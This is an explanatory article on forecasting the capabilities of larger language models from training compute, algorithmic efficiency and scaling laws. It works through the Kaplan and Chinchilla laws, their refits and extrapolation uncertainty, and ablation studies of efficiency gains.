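# Projecting the capabilities of much larger AI models from algorithmic efficiency and scale

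## Compute, efficiency and the steps of a projection

A capability projection is an estimate of what an AI model will be able to do, made before anyone has built it. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, forecasters usually consider how much computation a developer will use to train the model and how much performance the developer's methods will get from each unit of computation. Both quantities have grown for years at rates that people can try to measure. Forecasters extend the two trends, multiply them, and use the result to estimate what a future model could do.

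### Training compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and run trillions of them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then nudges the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

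Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, so four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a sense of scale, the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. The estimate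 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. (Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token. For those, N counts only the active ones.)

### Loss, and what reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining loss is the usual measure of how well a base model predicts text, which is the one task it is trained to do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities used here are invented, and each word is treated as one token. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.50 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The "surprise" at each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. The loss is the average of these, 2.00 nats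 per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 would have a lower loss of 1.77.

Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. For the first model it is about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. "Loss", "cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity" are therefore names for the same quantity. Developers compute it over a large body of held-out text, which is text they kept out of the training data.

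A model that predicts the next word well is also a good compressor, since predictable text takes less space to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the field's varied techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training this compressor.

Loss figures are hard to compare across model families, though. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that different tokenizers (the programs that cut up the text) and different datasets give different scores. If another tokenizer split "chocolate" in the chocolate sentence into "choc" and "olate", the second piece would be almost certain once the first had appeared. The total surprise would hardly change, but it would be averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss would drop from 2.0 to 1.5 without any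 improvement in the model.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards successful answers or actions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage and says that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later training lets the model access it. RL can have a large effect on capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL. A projection based on loss alone would have given the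 two models nearly the same capability.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers do not only train bigger models. They also find better designs, better training procedures and better data, and the standard way to put a number on all this is to ask how much compute it saves. Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method gets there with 10²⁴. The new method needs a third of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency, A, has tripled. If the developer now spends the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method, the model should be as good as one that the old method would have produced with 9 × 10²⁴. That larger figure is the effective compute, E:

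E = C × A

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same definition but says that "algorithmic progress", the common name for growth in A, is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data. Some papers, including *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), call the saving a compute-equivalent gain.

An efficiency gain is always relative to a chosen comparison, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the options. A researcher must pick a benchmark and a level of performance on it. In one study of image classifiers, the estimated time for the required compute to halve differed by up to a factor of ten depending on the level. Researchers can also measure the gain in two directions, by how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model.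 People often treat these as one number, but they can differ.

They differ when a gain is scale-dependent, meaning that the saving grows or shrinks with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an example with made-up figures. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Based on the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model with those methods. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Since compute also tripled, effective compute has gone up tenfold.

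The company can also measure the gain with compute held fixed. It trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is now 2.5. Both calculations are right. The first suits a projection in which training runs keep growing, and the second suits one in which the company has better methods but no additional chips.

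*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured growth in efficiency may result from growing compute rather than from many new inventions. If so, a forecaster who assumes slower growth in compute should also assume slower growth in efficiency, even though the formula treats the two (C and A) as separate factors.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two different rates. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls. Frontier efficiency is how quickly better methods improve the strongest models at a given compute budget. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* draws this distinction and illustrates catch-up efficiency with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used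 about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on tests.

Catching up can be quicker than advancing the frontier because the stronger model already exists and developers can use it. They can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a technique called distillation, or have the large one write training data. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Followers also know that the leader's results are possible, and sometimes how the leader achieved them. However, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there may improve a model as much as an enormous amount of extra compute would.

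Catch-up is also much easier to measure than frontier efficiency, because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier efficiency, researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs to estimate how well an old method would have done with more compute than anyone ever gave it. But a projection of a much larger model requires the frontier rate, and using a catch-up rate instead will probably overstate the result.

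### One scale for different tests

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers test models, no longer separate new models once they all score near 100%. Two models released years apart may therefore have no informative test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks. Suppose model X took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger, and that helps to show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory, a mathematical method from school examinations, to fit a capability for each model together with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))), so a model whose capability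 equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 takes the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and on that scale Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI cautions that a model's value may shift slightly as new results come in, even when its own scores have not changed.

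### From compute to tasks

A full projection has four steps: forecast compute, forecast efficiency, convert effective compute into loss, and convert loss and RL into performance on tasks. One example is projecting what the developer of the earlier 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model might have two years later.

The first step is to project compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate is about 17-fold, which brings the developer to 10²⁶ FLOP. This step relies on ordinary industrial evidence, such as past training runs, chip orders, data centres under construction and the money available to pay for them.

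Forecasters can estimate efficiency gains from statistics on released models or from controlled experiments that compare old and new training methods side by side. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the statistical approach and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. That is an eightfold gain in two years, which, combined with the forecast growth in compute, raises effective compute about 134-fold, to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter, which also counts gains from training after pretraining, gives a best guess of a tenfold gain every year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over the same two years and with the same compute forecast, that range implies that effective compute grows between about 70-fold and about 42,000-fold.

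The next step uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to training runs of several sizes, to calculate the loss that the baseline method would reach at the new effective compute. Theory and experiments are relevant to this conversion, as are the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since late 2026. Both companies plot loss against time, however, and Raschka would still like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

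The least certain step is predicting from loss what the model can do. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but general strength does not show which tasks the model can do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. The evidence for this step consists of benchmark results, indices such as the ECI, and comparisons of models before and after RL. RL also has to be forecast separately, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, there is too little public data on compute after pretraining to work out a trend. Some researchers skip loss altogether. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, relates a model's capability directly to the logarithm of its training compute, plus a term for the quality of its methods. This removes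 a step, but the methods term then combines everything that compute does not explain, including RL.

Outsiders usually lack the figures needed to start a projection, because developers often don't publish parameter counts, token counts or training compute. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing loss values shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

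## What scaling laws predict about loss

The scaling laws that predict loss from effective compute come from experiments on small models, which are cheap to train. Forecasters then extend the fitted curve to a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Two sweeps of training runs

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, so each tenfold increase in one of them cut the loss by the same percentage, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. When compute was used efficiently, its exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network had little effect. At a fixed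 number of parameters, deep narrow models and shallow wide ones differed in loss by only a few percent.

Because C = 6ND, a developer who doubles the model size on a fixed compute budget has to halve the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

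Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
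- They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, which became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test documents, although they warn that its larger training set may have contained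 more of the test text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the first sweep's error on the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a run judged partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rate. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the error. They first reproduced the old result, with an exponent of 0.84 for model size (Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size), and then corrected one thing at a time. Counting the compute in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, brought the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, an opening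 phase in which the learning rate rises, brought it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run moved it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) separately for each model size gave 0.50, even without lowering the learning rate during the run.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a big one. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct, removed the embeddings from the count, simulated training runs over the earlier range of model sizes, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. So Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended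 oversized models even if the Chinchilla law held exactly.

The two explanations overlap, and both studies arrive at roughly equal growth of parameters and data. An extrapolation can have the wrong slope even when the data fit a straight line closely. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the mistaken result, their linear fit had an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.99.

### The formula and the best split

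The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. (The letters E and A are the usual ones in this literature. They have nothing to do with the effective compute and algorithmic efficiency of the previous section.)

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Nobody can be certain which word follows "I really like", so some loss always remains. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, however well the developer trains them. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values are specific to their data, tokenizer and network design, so another developer would have to fit new values.

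Kaplan and colleagues' laws have no floor, so their exponents look very different from those of laws that do. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects several published exponents of about 0.05 for loss against compute, while Pearce and Song give 0.178 for the Chinchilla law. The smaller exponent describes the whole loss and the larger one only the part above the floor, so they can describe much the same data. But the floor matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted both kinds of law to five small models from the open Pythia family, then predicted the loss of the larger ones. Without a floor, the prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding the floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6% for one version of the training data and to 10% for another.

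The best split of a budget follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since D = C/(6N), the loss at fixed compute depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third one rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% fewer tokens would raise it. Solving for N and D gives

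N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Putting the best N and D back into the formula leaves a law in compute alone:

L − E = K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

K combines the other constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, γ is about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor.

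### A hundredfold extrapolation, with two fits

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the size term 0.083 and the data term 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. A model with ten times as many parameters and tokens would have 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens and 100 times the compute. Its two terms would shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. The total loss would be only about 6% lower, but the part above the floor would be halved.

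Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. The original constants did not fit these runs well, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because they had averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of the original lead authors later confirmed this. The early stop explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on model size.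 Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The same example now looks like this:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
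| Loss at Chinchilla's compute | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Size term, 700 billion parameters | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Data term, 14 trillion tokens | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Loss at 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two fits differ by under 0.04 at Chinchilla's own scale and by about twice that after the extrapolation. This gap is large in terms of compute. A loss of 1.89 takes less than five times Chinchilla's compute under the original formula but a hundred times under the refit. The original forecast of 1.814 is just below the refit's floor, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would reach it with this method and data.

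The refit deserves more trust because it describes the runs better and removes an inconsistency in the original paper. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, αA/N^α should equal βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, far more data than the model was trained on. With the refitted constants, both sides are about 0.028, and 20 tokens per parameter is close to optimal. The refitted floor still has a standard error of 0.03, and the hundredfold model's predicted loss is only 0.07 above it, so the amount of loss left to remove is quite uncertain.

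### How a better method enters the formula

Suppose that cleaner data makes each token as useful as two old ones. The forecaster replaces D with 2D. If a better design lets each parameter do the work of two, N becomes 2N. Either way the product 6ND doubles, so once the developer has split the budget afresh, the model performs as if compute had doubled. In general, if a method makes parameters m times and tokens n times as effective, the law becomes

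L − E = K/(mnC)^γ

The saving, mn, is then the same for small and huge runs, so a developer can measure it on small models with little compute. But cleaner data can also change the loss floor, and then a multiplier can't fully describe the gain.

If a method raises the exponent γ to a larger value γ′, the saving grows with compute, in proportion to C^(γ′/γ − 1), so a test on small models understates what a large run would gain. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scale-dependent gain in models that add layers during training: a 1.55-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP and a projected 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵. This increase corresponds to a γ only about 5% higher.

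A poor split of the compute budget produces the same pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula for the compute saved by switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's. With the refitted constants, the saving is about 1.4-fold at 10²¹ FLOP and about 17-fold at 10²⁵. The second figure is hypothetical because it assumes that developers would have kept building oversized models up to that scale.

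Researchers disagree about whether better methods can change the exponents. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of today's models fix them. In their account, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities makes loss fall with the cube root of training time. Loss also falls in inverse proportion to a network's width and depth. Together, these relationships imply that loss falls with the cube root of model size and the sixth root of compute. On this view, improvements in data and design change only the coefficients (A, B and K), so they can reduce the compute needed only by a constant factor until somebody finds a fundamentally different kind of model. The refitted exponents are consistent with this, as they are close to one third and γ is close to one sixth.

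By contrast, Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that a more sophisticated optimizer raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31. But they worked with a simplified mathematical model of learning and say it is an open question whether the effect carries over to large language models. Chen and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they trained real language models and tuned each design separately. The Chinchilla data can't settle the matter because the standard errors on α and β are around 6% of their values, about as large as the change Chen and colleagues describe.

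### When fresh text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their data, and the formula treats every token as new to the model. This becomes a serious restriction at larger scales. They estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would be best trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Chen and colleagues note that compute is growing faster than the stock of high-quality text, so developers will increasingly have to repeat data.

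A shortage of training data would limit how far loss could fall. Under the refitted constants, if Chinchilla's training data were fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.075 however large the model became. Even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the 1.886 of the balanced model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

In reality the infinitely large model would do worse still. With repeated data, models start to overfit: they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Larger models are more prone to this. In the formula, more parameters always lower the loss, so a forecaster who applies it to repeated data will tend to be too optimistic. *InfoLaw* (2026) found this error when it fitted a conventional law to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on mixtures that favoured better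 text, and extended the curve to 7 billion. The conventional law predicted lower losses than the larger models reached, and the gap widened with compute. A law that also accounted for the quality and repetition of the data predicted the losses closely.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a similar fix and tests it over a wider range. Its law, fitted only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger, in some cases after 64 passes through the same text. The result is encouraging, but the largest of these models had 600 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

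Liu and Gore are less worried about running out of text. They suspect that the number of training steps matters more than the number of distinct tokens, and that once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers can keep lowering the loss by training on it again. The runs they analyse don't really test this, because each makes a single pass through the data, so every additional step also brings new text and both explanations predict the same curve. Chen and colleagues reviewed experiments with many passes, which can separate the two explanations, and found that repeated tokens lower the loss less than new ones.

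### Sparse and overtrained models

Most of the fitted constants come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, N could mean all the parameters or only the active ones. For a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active, the size term in the refitted formula is 0.066 if N counts all the parameters and 0.136 if it counts only the active ones. The difference of 0.07 is most of the reduction in loss that Chinchilla would have gained from a hundred times more compute. The active count is right for estimating compute, but it leaves out the knowledge that the other parameters can hold, so these models need a separate scaling law.

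Early work suggested that the benefit of adding experts fades as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this was partly an artefact of training every model on the same number of tokens. In the later scaling laws that Chen and colleagues review, the advantage of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models over dense models instead grows with the training budget. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes one large public test. Marin, an open project for training language models, published a forecast loss of 2.252 for the 1e23 FLOPs model before training it, and the finished model had a lower loss.

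Developers of commercial models usually depart from the optimal split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. The ratio leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users will prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, a practice called overtraining.

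If a developer spends Chinchilla's training compute on a model with 14 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, or 500 tokens per parameter, the refit formula predicts a loss of 2.00, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. A balanced split would reach a loss of 2.00 with about 40% of the training compute, but the smaller model needs only about a fifth as much compute to run as Chinchilla. An outsider who knows only the training compute and assumes an optimal split will predict too low a loss for such a model.

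The optimal split may also drift. *Skaling* (2026) raises the two shortage terms together to a fitted power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The extra power does not move the minimum, so the derivation of the best split still holds, but the best-fitting values of α and β change. In the Farseer training runs, the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew, roughly as C^−0.14, which would roughly halve it over a hundredfold increase in compute. The new formula comes close to this trend, with an exponent of −0.11, while the Chinchilla form gives a slight rise, with an exponent of +0.03. The old advice seems more robust for Chinchilla's own data, where *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still holds after various changes to the analysis.

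### Far beyond the fitted range

The best public demonstration of a long extrapolation comes from Marin's Delphi models, a series trained with one recipe on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and used it to forecast the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the fit used 300 times less compute than the largest run. Marin published the forecast in advance, so nobody could adjust the curve to match the result.

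*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if researchers tune each run rigorously. An earlier survey had concluded that laws built on small models were unreliable.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give reasons to be more cautious. They fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including Delphi. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set of runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Most of the acceptable fits would lie closer together than these extremes, and a more thorough search for the best constants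 generally narrowed the range. But in an artificial example, two curves that both fitted within 1% of the best possible score still differed 75-fold.

A forecast can be right to 0.2% even when equally good fits disagree widely, largely because the curve is almost flat near its floor, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the refitted hundredfold example, a loss 0.2% lower would take about 37% more compute, and a loss 1% lower would take six times as much. A scaling law can therefore predict the next model's loss very well and still be a poor guide to how much compute a further improvement will require. The same magnification affects estimates of effective compute based on a published loss.

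*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some medium-sized runs out of the fit to test whether the curve predicts them, and repeating runs with different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance. It also points out that changing the data or the optimizer can change the curve itself. A developer who makes such a change between the small runs and the large one may have to train a new set of small models and fit the curve again.

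## Experiments that measure efficiency gains at different scales

Researchers can measure how much compute a new training method saves by training some models with it and others with the old method, then comparing how much each method needs to reach the same result. They can control what differs between the runs, which is impossible with models that companies have already released. Because these experiments are expensive, most use models thousands of times smaller than the ones forecasters care about.

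### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. When they retrained AlexNet, the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then counted the FLOP that later networks, mostly taken from public code, needed to reach the same accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it used half as many operations per pass through the training images and 22 times fewer passes. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. The doubling time was 17 months when the target was the more accurate ResNet-50, but only 6 months in machine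 translation.

The 44-fold gain depends on training details. In early runs, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet at exactly the 31st pass, because the learning rate fell tenfold at that point. Lowering the rate gradually instead often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold, with little effect on final accuracy. AlexNet had almost stopped improving after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would have cut the gain from 44 to 30.

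Hernandez and Brown also estimated how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest AI training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gives 7.5 million-fold. They called this the more speculative part of their work and suspected that 25 was too low, since it leaves out the progress needed to reach a capability for the first time. The 25-fold gain was also measured on models trained to match AlexNet's performance, which takes far less compute than the largest runs of 2018. For the kinds of system trained in those runs, they had only a few measurements over shorter periods, such as an 8-fold gain in about a year for a Go-playing system.

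### Taking a Transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, examines whether efficiency gains in language models depend on scale. The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped older versions of individual components into a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. A model with that loss is very weak, with a perplexity of 200, and a Transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach it.

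Most of the savings were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. A better optimizer saved 1.67-fold, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

These savings do not multiply. When the team reverted four components at once, the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold based on fitted curves, or 2.7-fold based on individual training runs. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the Transformer, gave 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team attributes this to the parts of a modern model suiting one another, so that an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern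 model than it did in the model it came from. A forecaster who multiplies savings from separate papers will therefore tend to overstate the total.

Multiplying the 7.9-fold gain by generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better tokenizers (1.6-fold) raises it to only about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used a statistical method to estimate a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Either that estimate was far too high, or the gains are much larger in larger models.

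### Two loss curves that diverge

To find out, Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. The team tuned learning rates separately for each design, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

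Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The table follows from these two formulas. The published constants are rounded, so the last column is approximate. The largest runs used only around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row after the first is an extrapolation.

| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer loss | LSTM loss | Compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.70 | 5.26 | 15 times as much |
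| 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 4.37 | 90 times as much |
| 10²⁰ | 3.09 | 3.71 | 540 times as much |
| 10²² | 2.68 | 3.23 | 3,200 times as much |

On a chart, the two curves stay about 0.6 nats apart vertically over this range. But both flatten as compute grows, so an LSTM needs more and more extra compute to make up the same 0.6 nats. The efficiency gain, which is the horizontal distance between the curves, grows about 200-fold from the first row to the last.

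The LSTM and Transformer curves, extrapolated to less compute, cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, and below that an LSTM would be the better choice. A researcher who tested the two designs only near the crossing would conclude that the Transformer saves no compute.

The team also trained an early-style Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the two curves are nearly parallel and the improvements save a similar share of compute at every scale the team tested. The optimizer comparison also gave nearly parallel curves.

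### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and later correcting the split between parameters and data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. Mixture-of-experts designs and the smaller improvements contribute another 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold and 2.8-fold a year in the earlier estimate. The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

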